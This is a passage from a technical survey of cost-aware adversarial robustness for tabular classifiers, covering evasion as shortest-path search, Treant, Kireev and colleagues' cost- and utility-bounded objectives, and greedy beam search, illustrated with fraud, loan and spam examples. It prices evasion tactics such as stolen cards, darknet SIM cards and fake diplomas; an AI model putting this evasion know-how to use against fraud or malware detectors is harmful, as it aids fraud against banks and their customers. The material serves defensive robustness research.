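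They then trained a more robust ensemble with a method they called adversarial boosting. Before growing each new tree, they searched for the change of up to 28 pixels in each training image that would bring the current ensemble closest to an error, and added the changed images to the training data. After 1,000 rounds, evading the new ensemble required changing more pixels than evading any other model in the comparison. But the new ensemble was easier to evade than the original one under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Training against a constraint that doesn't match the real attacker's can therefore make a detector easier to evade.

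### Evasion as a shortest path

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, described the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a version of the input that the attacker can produce, and each edge is a single change with a price. The cost of an attack is the sum of the prices along its path:

C(x₁ → x₂ → ... → xₙ) = Σᵢ ω(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁).

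The least-cost attack is the shortest path from the original input to any node that the classifier mislabels. If a change costs more in one direction than in the other, each direction has its own edge with its own cost. An impossible change has no edge. The graph for the payment example has eight nodes, and the shortest path to a score below 0.5 is the $20 edge for a new card.

Uniform-cost search visits nodes in order of their cost from the start, so the first evading node it reaches is the cheapest, but it may have to visit a huge number of nodes first. A* search adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far, which steers it towards the threshold. It still finds the cheapest attack if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

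For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b whose edge prices are distances in some norm, Kulynych and colleagues used the estimate

h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, which for L1 prices is the largest absolute weight. With those prices, h is the same as Lowd and Meek's least cost for continuous features under uniform prices. It is a safe estimate because an attacker who can change features by any amount never pays more than one who has to choose among real options.

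The main experiment attacked a Twitter bot detector that was 88% accurate, starting from 41 accounts it had labelled as bots. Numeric features were divided into 20 bands, and each change moved one feature up or down a band, or added or removed an app. On average, an account needed 2.2 changes to pass as human and 3.9 to pass with at least 75% confidence. The true minimum cost was up to 26 times the continuous estimate for the first goal and up to 486 times for the second. A defender who relied on the continuous estimate, which ignores the gaps between possible feature values, would greatly underestimate some attack costs.

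A* examined up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. Multiplying its estimate of the remaining cost by five made the search about a thousand times faster and still guaranteed a cost of at most five times the minimum. In the 2.2-change attack, the faster search found the minimum every time.

Kulynych and colleagues also measured attacks in dollars. Online services charged about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and the attacker could buy more of these but not remove any. 70% of the accounts could pass as human, at an average minimum cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. Only 19% could pass with 75% confidence, at an average of $57.60. The averages exclude accounts that no purchase could disguise, for which c* is infinite. The success rate of the first attack would stay at 70% for any budget of $281.60 or more.

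The optimality guarantee is harder to get for nonlinear classifiers, because a safe estimate can take a long time to compute. Kireev and colleagues later gave up the guarantee for a faster greedy search.

### Rewriting rules and a total budget

The first two methods find attacks on a finished classifier. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, put the attacker's prices into the training of the trees themselves. Their attacker has a list of rewriting rules R and a total budget K. A rule has the form

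[a, b] → [δₗ, δᵤ], for feature f at cost k.

If the feature's value lies between a and b, the attacker may add any amount between δₗ and δᵤ to it at a cost of k. The attacker can use rules repeatedly and in any order, as long as the total cost is at most K.

Calzavara and colleagues chose the costs themselves, in units that don't correspond to money. In a dataset on credit card defaults, for example, lowering a reported bill of between 20,000 and 500,000 Taiwan dollars by 4,000 costs 10 units. In a census dataset, a divorced person can claim never to have married at a cost of 1 unit, while adding up to four hours to the working week costs 100.

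Ordinary training picks the question that best separates the training rows, whereas Treant picks the one with the lowest loss after the attacker has made the most damaging changes within the budget. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven rows whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, using the sum of squared errors as the loss.

1. An ordinary tree with one question sends the first three rows to a leaf that predicts −1 and the other four to a leaf that predicts 2. The loss is 2.
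2. The attacker can push the row with value 0 across the threshold. Its squared error rises from 1 to 4, and the total loss from 2 to 5.
3. Treant expects this move and chooses predictions of −1.5 and 1.6 instead. The attacker's best move is still the same, but now the loss is only 3.7.
4. A second question splits the right-hand leaf into two, which predict 1 and 2. This looks like an improvement, but the attacker now does better by leaving the row with value 0 where it was, and the loss rises to 3.75.
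5. Treant therefore requires that a new question never make the attacker's old choice worse than the alternatives. The two new leaves predict 1.5 and 2, and the loss falls to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues compared a forest of such trees with their own version of adversarial boosting and with Robust Trees, a 2019 method designed for L∞ limits. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The attacker's budget was the same in training and testing.

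| Dataset and largest budget | Treant | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 120 | 0.887 | 0.793 | 0.528 |
| Wine quality, 120 | 0.801 | 0.732 | 0.544 |
| Credit card default, 60 | 0.744 | 0.622 | 0.613 |

At the smallest budgets, Treant had little or no advantage, and on the census data adversarial boosting was slightly ahead, 0.902 to 0.897. Treant's advantage also depends on the rules describing the attacker correctly, since the same rules were used in both training and testing.

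### A separate limit for each feature

Chen and colleagues used a simpler constraint. For each feature j, the attacker can choose any value in the range

[xʲ − lⱼ, xʲ + hⱼ],

where lⱼ limits decreases and hⱼ limits increases. An expert rates the cost of each direction as negligible, low, medium or high, and cheaper changes get wider limits. The rating can take account of money, but also of lost functionality and suspicion. For instance, sending many more tweets costs a spammer little money but makes the account easier to catch.

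This constraint is easy to build into a tree. When the tree splits on whether feature j is below η, the attacker can move a row to the other side only if the row's value for j lies between η − hⱼ and η + lⱼ. The training algorithm goes through these rows one by one, puts each on whichever side makes the split worse, and scores the split on the result. In one illustration with six points, the ordinary split classifies all six correctly without an attack but only four under attack. The robust split classifies five correctly in both cases.

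Chen and colleagues ran their main test on a filter for malicious links on Twitter, which used 25 features scaled from 0 to 1. They measured robustness as the least total cost of evasion. Each unit of change cost 1 for negligible-cost features, 2 for low-cost features and 4 for medium-cost features, and high-cost features could not be changed. They trained 19 models with different limits. The table compares two of these with an ordinary model and two Robust Trees models. The four numbers in brackets are the limits for negligible-, low-, medium- and high-cost features.

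| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for every feature, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for every feature, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Separate limits (0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0) | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Separate limits (0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03) | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

The paper's main result is that separate limits raised the cost of evasion from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. Part of this increase may come from model size, because the ordinary model had 30 trees and the others had 150 deeper ones. The model with the highest cost in the table, 0.156, uses the same limit for every feature, but it blocks 12% of harmless links. The clearest evidence for separate limits comes from comparing the last row with the 0.03 model, which has the same number of trees. The model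 with separate limits costs more to evade, is more accurate and blocks about half as many harmless links.

Wider limits in training did not always raise the cost of evasion. When Chen and colleagues kept the limits in the same proportions but raised the widest from 0.12 to 0.32, the cost of evasion fell from 0.106 to 0.034. They concluded that defenders need to tune the limits by experiment.

### Weights based on the data

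For neural networks, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, kept PGD and replaced the usual norm constraint with

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where δ is the change to the input and Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, it contains one weight per feature, and doubling a weight halves the distance that the feature can move. When a step goes too far, the method multiplies the whole change by ε/‖Ωδ‖ₚ. This is quick to compute, but it generally doesn't give the nearest allowed point.

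Erdemir and colleagues derived most of their weights from the data. One version allows larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the label. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, in which Ω depends on how the features vary together. It allows larger changes when they follow the usual pattern, such as raising a person's age and number of dependents together, than when they break it. Later researchers pursued the same aim with explicit rules mined from data.

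They tested the Mahalanobis version on malicious PDF files altered by EvadeML, an attack that can add, remove and swap objects in a file. An undefended network caught 11.1% of the altered files. Training with an ordinary L2 limit raised this to 87.4%, and training with the Mahalanobis limit to 92.9%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered files. For Windows malware, they also tried allowing changes only to the three groups of features that the test attacks could affect. This restriction, based on expert knowledge, gave the best results in most settings.

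On Twitter spam data, the Mahalanobis version also did better against standard attacks without such weighting. At one setting, it caught 88.8% of the accounts altered by the DeepFool attack, compared with 53.2% for ordinary adversarial training. The benefit therefore can't come only from matching the attacker's constraints more closely.

Weights based on importance can rank features in the opposite order from the attacker's prices. In the payment example, changing the card costs $20 and affects the score most, so a rule that allows larger changes to important features would make it the easiest change. The credit experiment also avoided the difficulty with categories, because Erdemir and colleagues dropped categorical features without a natural order and treated the other features as continuous.

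### Three shapes of constraint

Let cᵢ be the price of the change to field i, or zero if the attacker leaves it alone. If we use the attacker's prices throughout, the three kinds of constraint are:

- **separate limits**: cᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every field;
- **a weighted norm**, here L2: √(Σᵢ cᵢ²) ≤ ε;
- **an additive total**: Σᵢ cᵢ ≤ ε.

Suppose the thief has $0.25 and the bank flags payments that score above 0.7. With separate limits, each field has a limit of $0.25.

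| Changes | Score | Highest single price | Weighted L2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Email | 0.75 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Device and email | 0.65 | $0.20 | $0.22 | $0.30 |
| Card | 0.40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The thief can afford to change either the device or the email address, but neither change alone evades the detector. Changing both would evade it but costs $0.30, which is over the thief's budget. Separate limits allow the combination because each change is affordable by itself, and the weighted L2 norm allows it because the norm is smaller than the sum of the two costs, so only the additive total correctly rules it out.

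Lowering the separate limits doesn't fix this. Limits of $0.10 for the device and $0.15 for the email address would keep the total within $0.25, but would also forbid the email change, which the thief can afford. Any set of separate limits that allows both single changes also allows the pair. If the limit on each of n fields equals the whole budget, an attacker could spend up to n times that budget. Separate limits aren't as expressive as Treant's rules when the attacker has a total budget, although Chen and colleagues write that their constraint is.

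Setting every limit to the full budget errs on the side of safety, because the limits allow everything the thief can afford and more. But the detector then has to resist combinations that nobody with that budget could buy, and may lose accuracy for no benefit.

Separate limits on each feature are popular for trees because each question in a tree tests only one feature. Whether the attacker can push a row across a threshold depends only on that feature's value and limits, regardless of earlier questions. Kireev and colleagues explain that this independence splits a problem with many dimensions into simple one-dimensional ones. For the same reason, PGD can clip each feature separately.

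A weighted norm suits neural networks because PGD can shrink a change that is too large with a single multiplication. If p = 1 and the weights are prices, the norm also adds up the costs of the individual changes. For one-hot categories, the new value's entry is weighted by the price of switching to it and the old value's entry has zero weight, so the weighted L1 distance between two real records equals the cost of turning one into the other.

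A limit on the attacker's total cost fits graph search and integer programming, which already add up costs. It is harder to use in tree training, because budget spent at one split is no longer available at the next. Treant therefore records how much the attacker has spent to move each training row to its current place in the tree. To keep this record simple, it doesn't let a tree split on the same changeable feature twice along one path. Kireev and colleagues list Treant's attacker, defined by Calzavara and colleagues, under per-feature constraints, but the definition limits the total.

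## 2022: the cost-bounded objective and its surrogate form

In August 2022, Kireev and colleagues posted a paper that added a limit on the attacker's total cost to the optimisation problem behind PGD training. They presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in early 2023. Their attacker has a budget in dollars, as some earlier ones did, but the defender can train a neural network against it with much the same tools as against an L2 or L∞ attacker.

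### From a distance limit to a cost limit

Kireev and colleagues start from the norm-bounded objective and change it in two steps. In all three problems, the attacker chooses x' from the feasible set 𝓕(x, y).

1. Norm-bounded: maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.
2. Cost-bounded, exact: maximise 1[F(x') ≠ y] subject to c(x, x') ≤ ε.
3. Cost-bounded, surrogate: maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to c(x, x') ≤ ε.

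In the exact problem, the budget ε is an amount of money or effort instead of a distance, and the attacker wants any error instead of the highest loss, so all inputs within budget that evade the classifier are equally good. The surrogate problem brings back the continuous loss and keeps the cost limit, so it differs from the norm-bounded problem only in the constraint. Kireev and colleagues chose a budget over the least-cost search of 2005 because it let them reuse recent methods for building defences.

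The fraudulent payment that scores 0.90 shows how the two cost-bounded problems differ. With $10, the thief can afford a new device, a new email address, both or neither. The exact objective is 0 for all four options, so none is better than another. The surrogate loss is highest, at 0.62, when the thief changes both, although the detector still flags the payment. With $25, the thief can afford all eight combinations of changes, and four of them get past the detector. Any of those four maximizes the exact objective, including changing the card alone for $20. The surrogate loss is highest for the most expensive combination, which is all three changes for $20.30.

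With two classes, an attacker who solves the surrogate problem perfectly also solves the exact one. Cross-entropy rises whenever the score of the correct class falls, so if any affordable input evades the detector, the affordable input with the highest loss does too. Since the affordable inputs are still separate points, Kireev and colleagues use graph search to attack trained models and a relaxation for training.

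### What counts as a cost

The only condition on the cost function is that an unchanged input costs nothing and any change costs something. A change that would be free in practice can be given a very small price. For HomeCredit, a dataset of about 300,000 home loan applications, Kireev and colleagues charge $0.10 for applying at a different hour or on a different weekday.

Features don't have to be numeric. A list of prices for switching between values is enough, and the prices can come from very different sources. In the same dataset, changing a phone field costs $10, the price of a SIM card on darknet markets. Putting a friend's car in the applicant's name until the bank has decided costs $100, and a fake university diploma costs $1,000. The last two prices are guesses meant as examples.

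The cost may depend on the direction of a change, and a direct change may cost more than the same change made in two steps. A thief would then take the two steps, so c(x, x') should be the price of the cheapest sequence of changes from x to x'.

The most controversial omission is the usual requirement that an adversarial example still belong to its original class, as a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement because an attack that is feasible, affordable and successful is a threat even if it changes the record's meaning. This is reasonable for card fraud, since a disguised payment is still fraudulent, but less convincing for loans. HomeCredit applicants can raise their income at a cost of $1 per dollar, and someone who really earns more may be more likely to repay. The objective would still count approving that applicant as an error,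 because it compares the decision with the label of the original application.

### The price of a better credit score

Some costs aren't proportional to the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues give the example of credit piggybacking, in which a person with a poor credit score pays someone with a good one to share a credit account. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1, that the donor has a perfect score, and that each deal moves the buyer's score to the average of the two:

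x' = (x + 1)/2.

Each deal therefore halves the buyer's distance from 1. After n deals, 1 − x' = (1 − x)/2ⁿ, so reaching x' takes n = log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x')) deals. If each one costs C, the total is

c(x, x') = C · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x')).

Kireev and colleagues set C at $10,000. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = $10,000. Raising one from 0.9 to 0.95 costs $10,000 × log₂(0.1/0.05), which is also $10,000, although the increase is only a fifth as large. A distance limit of 0.25 would allow the first change, but it would also let the second applicant go from 0.9 to a perfect score of 1, which no finite amount of money can buy under this formula.

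Because the formula allows fractions of a deal, it gives a cost of about $23,200 for going from 0.5 to 0.9. Two deals reach only 0.875, so the applicant would have to pay $30,000 for three. Underestimating the cost is the safer error for the defender. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't fully realistic, since nobody outside the agencies knows exactly how they compute their scores. But every unit on the scale log₂(1 − x) costs the same, so methods designed for linear costs can handle the formula.

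### A separate budget for each payment

A single budget sets the same spending limit for every payment, although a thief has reason to spend more on disguising a large one. In their conference talk, Kireev and colleagues show a thief disguising a $267 payment by changing the card from Visa to Mastercard for $20, the email address for $0.50 and the billing country from Italy to the UK for $14. The disguise costs $34.50 and leaves a profit of $232.50. On a $28 payment, the same disguise would lose the thief $6.50. A thief with a fixed budget of $50 would buy the disguise for both payments, and one with $30 would buy it for neither.

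To represent such differences, Kireev and colleagues define the gain g(x'), which is what the attacker receives if x' gets through, and the utility, which is the gain minus the cost. The **utility-bounded objective** is

maximise 1[F(x') ≠ y] subject to g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. If the attacker's changes don't affect the gain, then g(x') = g(x), and the constraint becomes

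c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ.

This is the cost-bounded objective with a budget of ε(x) = g(x) − τ for each input. With τ = $20, the thief would spend up to $247 on the $267 payment and up to $8 on the $28 payment. The spammer of 2004 followed almost the same rule, but gained the same amount from every message.

The utility-bounded attacker seeks enough profit rather than the maximum. In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues consider an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget, and report that preliminary results differed only marginally from those for the cost-bounded attacker. This makes sense if the gain is fixed, because the most profitable attack is then the cheapest successful one. The profit-maximising attacker then fails where the cost-bounded one succeeds only if the cheapest evasion costs at least as much as the gain.

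### Whether changes have to go unnoticed

Kireev and colleagues have two objections to requiring that changes to tabular data be imperceptible. First, it is unclear what "imperceptible" means for a table. If raising an amount from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, it is hard to say where perceptible changes begin. Second, imperceptibility may be irrelevant. A thief who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and still gets past the detector profits more, even though the change is obvious. In the $267 payment, changing the billing country, card and email costs the thief $34.50, whether or not a person would notice the changes.

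Other researchers want to keep the requirement because detectors often work alongside people. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) describe a bank customer who puts false information in a loan application. The application must convince the model and look credible to an expert who may read it. Ballet and colleagues assume that the expert checks the most important fields, such as income, so the customer should alter the others. They measure perceptibility with a norm of the change that weights each feature by its importance.

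Their attack succeeded about 95% of the time on three of four financial datasets and 86% on the other. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, a standard image attack, but smaller once weighted by importance. No expert took part in the experiment. Ballet and colleagues instead used each feature's correlation with the label as a stand-in for the expert's attention, so the results show that attackers can avoid highly correlated features, but not that people would miss the changes.

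Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, modelled real reviewers more closely. They worked on fraud detection at Sony and weighted each field according to how likely human investigators were to check it. Their attacks altered up to 64% fewer of the most-checked fields than existing attacks did. They built the attacks on their own model, where they could make every fraudulent transaction pass, and then tried them on a production system, where 13.6% succeeded.

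*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people notice changes in a table more easily than changes in pixels. It illustrates this with two medical records, before and after an attack, that are easy to tell apart. The paper lists seven properties of an imperceptible attack, including that it alters few features, avoids outliers, and keeps related features, such as age and age group, consistent. *TabAttackBench* (2025), also by He, Ouyang and colleagues, uses four of these properties to compare attacks on eleven datasets.

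The side-by-side comparison is misleading for fraud because a reviewer sees only the record that the thief submits. From a payment with a Mastercard and a UK billing address, the reviewer can't tell that the thief first tried a Visa and an Italian address. A record that looks odd by itself can still expose the thief, so the properties about outliers and consistency are more relevant than those about distance from the original.

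Kireev and colleagues reply that attackers can measure the risk of detection in money, by estimating the probability of getting caught and subtracting the expected loss from the gain. If the disguise on the $267 payment gives reviewers a 10% chance of stopping it, the expected loss is $26.70, and the thief's expected profit falls from $232.50 to $205.80.

This answers the objection in principle, but the risk depends on which changes the thief makes, so the gain is no longer fixed and the simple formula for each payment's budget no longer applies. Counting the expected loss as a cost restores the formula, but then the total cost may not equal the sum of the costs of the separate changes. For example, switching only the billing country to the UK could leave an Italian card with a British address, which looks suspicious. Switching the card as well could remove the mismatch, so the second change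 would lower the risk instead of raising it. Kireev and colleagues' attack and training method both assume additive costs.

The two sides' positions overlap. Kireev and colleagues point out that the weights of Ballet and Cartella amount to a cost function in which important features cost more to change. Cartella and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if it passes the fraud check unnoticed, which doesn't require the change to be small. In practice, the difference depends on whether anyone reviews the records. An attacker has no reason to spend money on making changes subtle if nobody does. But if someone does, a defender who counts only the price of cards and email addresses will underestimate the attacker's costs. That error is safe, but it may lead the defender to give up accuracy to stop attacks that reviewers would have caught.

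Attack costs also matter to practitioners who work with data other than tables. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), an interview study, found that people in industry judged attacks more by equipment cost, ease of deployment, and potential for mass production.

### Charging for cost instead of limiting it

A budget is a hard limit. Another way to take account of cost is to subtract it from the attacker's objective:

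maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) − λ · c(x, x').

Here λ is the extra loss needed to justify spending another dollar. Ballet and colleagues' attack has this form, with perceptibility in place of dollar cost. The attacker's best choice for the payment that scores 0.90 depends on λ as follows.

| λ, per dollar | Best choice | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | All three changes | $20.30 | passes |
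| 0.11 to 1.50 | Device and email | $0.30 | flagged |
| 1.50 to 1.70 | Device | $0.10 | flagged |
| Above 1.70 | No change | $0.00 | flagged |

A thief with exactly $20 can evade the detector by changing the card, but no value of λ leads to that choice. Any λ low enough to justify a $20 card also justifies spending another 30 cents on the device and email. Varying the penalty therefore can't replace a search under a hard budget when the options are discrete.

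A penalty fits better when the attacker has a budget for a whole population. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker change the distribution of the data from P₀ to P, and limit the Wasserstein distance W_c(P, P₀), which is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

maximise E_P[ℓ] subject to W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

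This attacker can save money on easy inputs and spend it on hard ones. The five payments from the earlier example cost $0, $0.10, $0.30, $20 and $20 to disguise, or $8.08 on average. A gang with an average budget of $8.08 gets all five through, but one limited to $8.08 per payment gets only three through. An average budget suits a gang that pools its money, while a limit on each payment is a better fit for attackers who decide payment by payment.

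Sinha and colleagues use a duality result that connects the average budget to a penalty, here called γ:

max E_P[ℓ] over all P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[ max over z of (ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)) ] }.

Here z₀ is an original example and z is the attacker's modified version. The missing $20 option is no longer a problem, because the attacker can mix strategies. With many copies of the same payment and an average budget of $20 per copy, the gang can make all three changes on 98.5% of them and only the device and email changes on the rest. This gives a higher average cross-entropy than changing the card on every payment, although 1.5% of the payments now fail.

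In practice, Sinha and colleagues choose γ and give up control over ρ. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find quickly. They can then guarantee a limit on the worst-case average loss, but only for small to moderate attacks. Their results also require a continuous cost, typically a squared distance, so they don't cover a list of card prices. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the penalty as a common practical substitute for the hard Wasserstein limit and studies strong attackers, for whom the inner problem can have many peaks.

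*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that ordinary adversarial training is a special case of the Wasserstein problem. If changes within a distance ε have zero cost and larger changes have infinite cost, the average cost is finite only if practically every example changes by at most ε.

### People who game a classifier

Economists and computer scientists have a similar model for people who aren't attackers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that admits applicants partly by the number of books in their homes, because this number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

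In their model, a jury publishes a classifier f that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A contestant with features x then chooses x' to maximise f(x') − c(x, x'). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected contestant finds the accepted x' with the lowest cost and moves there if that cost is less than 2. Apart from ties, this is the utility-bounded objective with a gain of 2 and τ = 0.

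The jury's position differs more from that of a bank facing fraud. Hardt and colleagues point out that the game isn't zero-sum, since the college and a good student both benefit when the student gets in. Some contestants therefore change their features to get a decision that is correct anyway. Kireev and colleagues add that strategic classification usually fixes the gain at +1 or −1, whereas the attackers in their model can have a different gain for each input, such as the payment amount.

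Hardt and colleagues also proved that the jury's task is tractable for separable costs, which have the form max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}, but that for general costs it is NP-hard even to approximate the jury's best result closely. The price of extra books is separable. The piggybacking cost is too if lowering a score is free, with both functions equal to −C · log₂(1 − x). A card switch that costs $20 in either direction is not separable.

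Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, apply the idea of self-interested opponents to images. Their opponents have a norm limit but benefit only from certain errors. For example, someone tampering with road signs might gain more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from other mistakes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who wants any error, and it classified 45.5% of images correctly under that attack. Against opponents who wanted one particular wrong answer for each class, the same network averaged 69.9%. It scored 79.8% on unaltered images, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that some of this loss comes from guarding against errors that nobody wants to cause.

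### What an error costs the defender

In this literature, "cost" can also mean the harm an error does to the defender. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) put these harms in a matrix, where entry Cⱼₖ is the harm done when an attacker makes an input of class j pass as class k. For a malware detector, the entry for malicious programs that pass as harmless would be high, and the entry for the reverse error would be low or zero. Training then puts more weight on preventing the harmful errors.

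The attacker in their experiments has an ordinary L∞ limit. Changing the matrix affects which errors the defender tries hardest to prevent, but not which inputs the attacker can produce. The attacker's cost function does affect which inputs the attacker can produce, while leaving the harm from each error unchanged. If the price of stolen cards rose from $20 to $40, fewer thieves could afford them, but a missed $267 payment would do the bank as much damage as before.

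Kireev and colleagues describe Zhang and Evans as a notable exception to the practice of treating all adversarial examples as equally important. Zhang and Evans's matrix distinguishes only between classes, so a missed $28 payment counts the same as a missed $267 one. The gain g(x) distinguishes the two payments, but it measures what the attacker earns. In card fraud, that may be close to what the bank loses. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital can do far more damage than the attackers collect, so a defender who sets budgets by the attackers' gain would give it too little weight.

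## Solving the exact problem by graph search

The exact cost-bounded problem is to determine whether any affordable change gets past the classifier. For a payment with three changeable fields, a thief can check all eight combinations. Each additional field at least doubles that number. In HomeCredit, where an applicant can change 28 fields, every application has at least 2²⁸ versions, or about 268 million. Kireev and colleagues therefore attacked trained models with a search that checks only a small fraction of the versions and can miss an affordable change that works.

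### The knapsack problem

No known shortcut avoids this growth in every case, because the exact problem contains a famous hard one. In the knapsack problem, a bag holds a limited weight, and each of several items has a weight and a value. The question is whether some selection that fits in the bag is worth at least V. Anyone who could solve every case of the exact cost-bounded problem could also solve this one:

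1. Turn each item into a field that the thief can change or leave alone.
2. Let the price of the change be the item's weight, and let the drop in the score be the item's value.
3. Let the budget be the bag's limit, and let the drop needed to evade the detector be V.

The attacker can then evade the detector within budget exactly when a selection of items worth V fits in the knapsack. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so the exact problem is too, even if the score and the total cost are both simple sums. Dalvi and colleagues used the same argument to show that finding the least-cost attack on a spam filter is NP-hard.

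Their rounding method shows how much easier the problem becomes when the numbers are coarse. Let M(i, w) be the lowest price of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i fields. Then

M(i, w) = min{ M(i − 1, w), priceᵢ + M(i − 1, w − dropᵢ) },

where the first option leaves field i alone and the second changes it. The price is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if w is still positive when no fields remain. For the payment that scores 0.90, take units of 0.05. The device lowers the score by 2 units, the email address by 3 and the card by 10, and the thief needs 8. The device and email together give only 5, so M(2, 8) is infinite. The card gives more than enough, so M(3, 8) = $20 + M(2, −2) = $20.

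Dalvi and colleagues also found a quick test that can rule out an attack without a search. No combination of changes lowers the score by more per dollar than the best single change. In the example, the best single change is changing the device, which lowers the score by 0.10 for $0.10, or 1.00 per dollar. A thief with $0.30 can therefore lower the score by at most 0.30, which is less than the necessary 0.40. The test can't confirm that an attack exists. For a thief with $10, the test's upper limit is a drop of 10, but the largest drop the thief can achieve is 0.25.

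Both methods require each change to have a fixed effect on the score. In a neural network or an ensemble of trees, the effect of a new device can depend on the card and the email address. Kantchelian and colleagues proved their hardness result for trees by building an ensemble from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, can all hold at once. Each variable becomes a feature and each condition becomes a small tree. Finding an input with the label the attacker wants then amounts to solving the puzzle, which makes the problem hard even for an attacker with no spending limit.

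### Best value first

Kireev and colleagues search the kind of graph that Kulynych and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each node is a feasible input, and each edge is a change to a single feature, with a cost. The program works out a node's neighbours only when it reaches that node, and never builds the whole graph.

Changing a single field can produce many neighbours at different prices. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues show a payment with an epfl.ch email address and three other domains the thief could switch to, at prices from $0.02 to $6. The search selects gmail.com, which costs $0.50.

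Numeric features have too many possible values to list, so the search considers only values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but can cause it to miss attacks. Suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000, the bank would approve anyone who earns $41,200, and each extra dollar of apparent income costs $1. The cheapest attack costs $1,200. On a grid with steps of $5,000, the next value is $45,000, so the search finds no attack within a budget of $2,000, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

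The search runs as follows.

1. Put the original input in a queue.
2. Take the highest-rated version from the queue. If the classifier mislabels it, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, list every version that differs from it in one feature. Discard those that the search has already examined and those that cost more than ε in total.
4. Rate the remaining versions and add them to the queue.
5. Keep only the B highest-rated versions in the queue and go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, the search has failed.

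For a fraudulent payment, the rating of a move from version v to version t is the drop in the fraud score per dollar:

r(v, t) = (f(v) − f(t)) / c(v, t).

The number B is the beam size. With no limit on B, the search discards no candidates and eventually finds an evading version within the spending limit if the grid contains one. With B = 1, the search is greedy and keeps only the change with the best rating at each step. Kireev and colleagues chose B = 1 and called the result the Universal Greedy algorithm.

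The search stops as soon as the decision flips, so it targets the exact objective. But the continuous score guides the search, for the same reason that gradient methods use a surrogate loss. Because the search needs only scores, not gradients, it works on tree-based models as well as neural networks.

The limit in step 3 applies to the total cost of turning the original into the new version. Undoing a change returns its cost to the budget, because the attacker pays only for the version they finally submit. Getting a score from the detector doesn't count toward the limit. Kireev and colleagues write that the search needs thousands of scores, which is no obstacle for a bank testing its own detector but would be for a thief who had to submit a payment to get each one.

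### A thief with $20

The payment that scores 0.90 shows how the greedy search can fail. With a budget of $20, the thief can afford any one of the three changes.

| First change | Price | Drop in score | Drop per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Email | $0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Card | $20.00 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The greedy search keeps the device change and discards the other two. It can then add the email change, but not the card, because the device and card together cost $20.10. After the email change, the score is 0.65 and the thief has $19.70 left, too little for the $20 card. The only move left is to undo the device change, but the thief still can't afford the card, since the email address and card together cost $20.20. The queue is now empty, so the search reports failure, although the card alone would have got the payment through.

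The same thing happens at every budget from $20 to $20.19. From $20.20 the search succeeds, because after it undoes the device change, the budget covers both the card and the email address. From $20.30 the search makes all three changes.

With B = 3, the card stays in the queue. The search examines the device change, the email change and the two together, all of which leave the payment flagged, then returns to the card, which scores 0.40 and passes. A beam of two would have dropped the card, which has the third-best rating. Against a real detector, an attacker may have many more cheap changes that push the card out of the queue. For example, an email domain that costs $0.20 and lowers the score by only 0.01 still has twice the card's rating.

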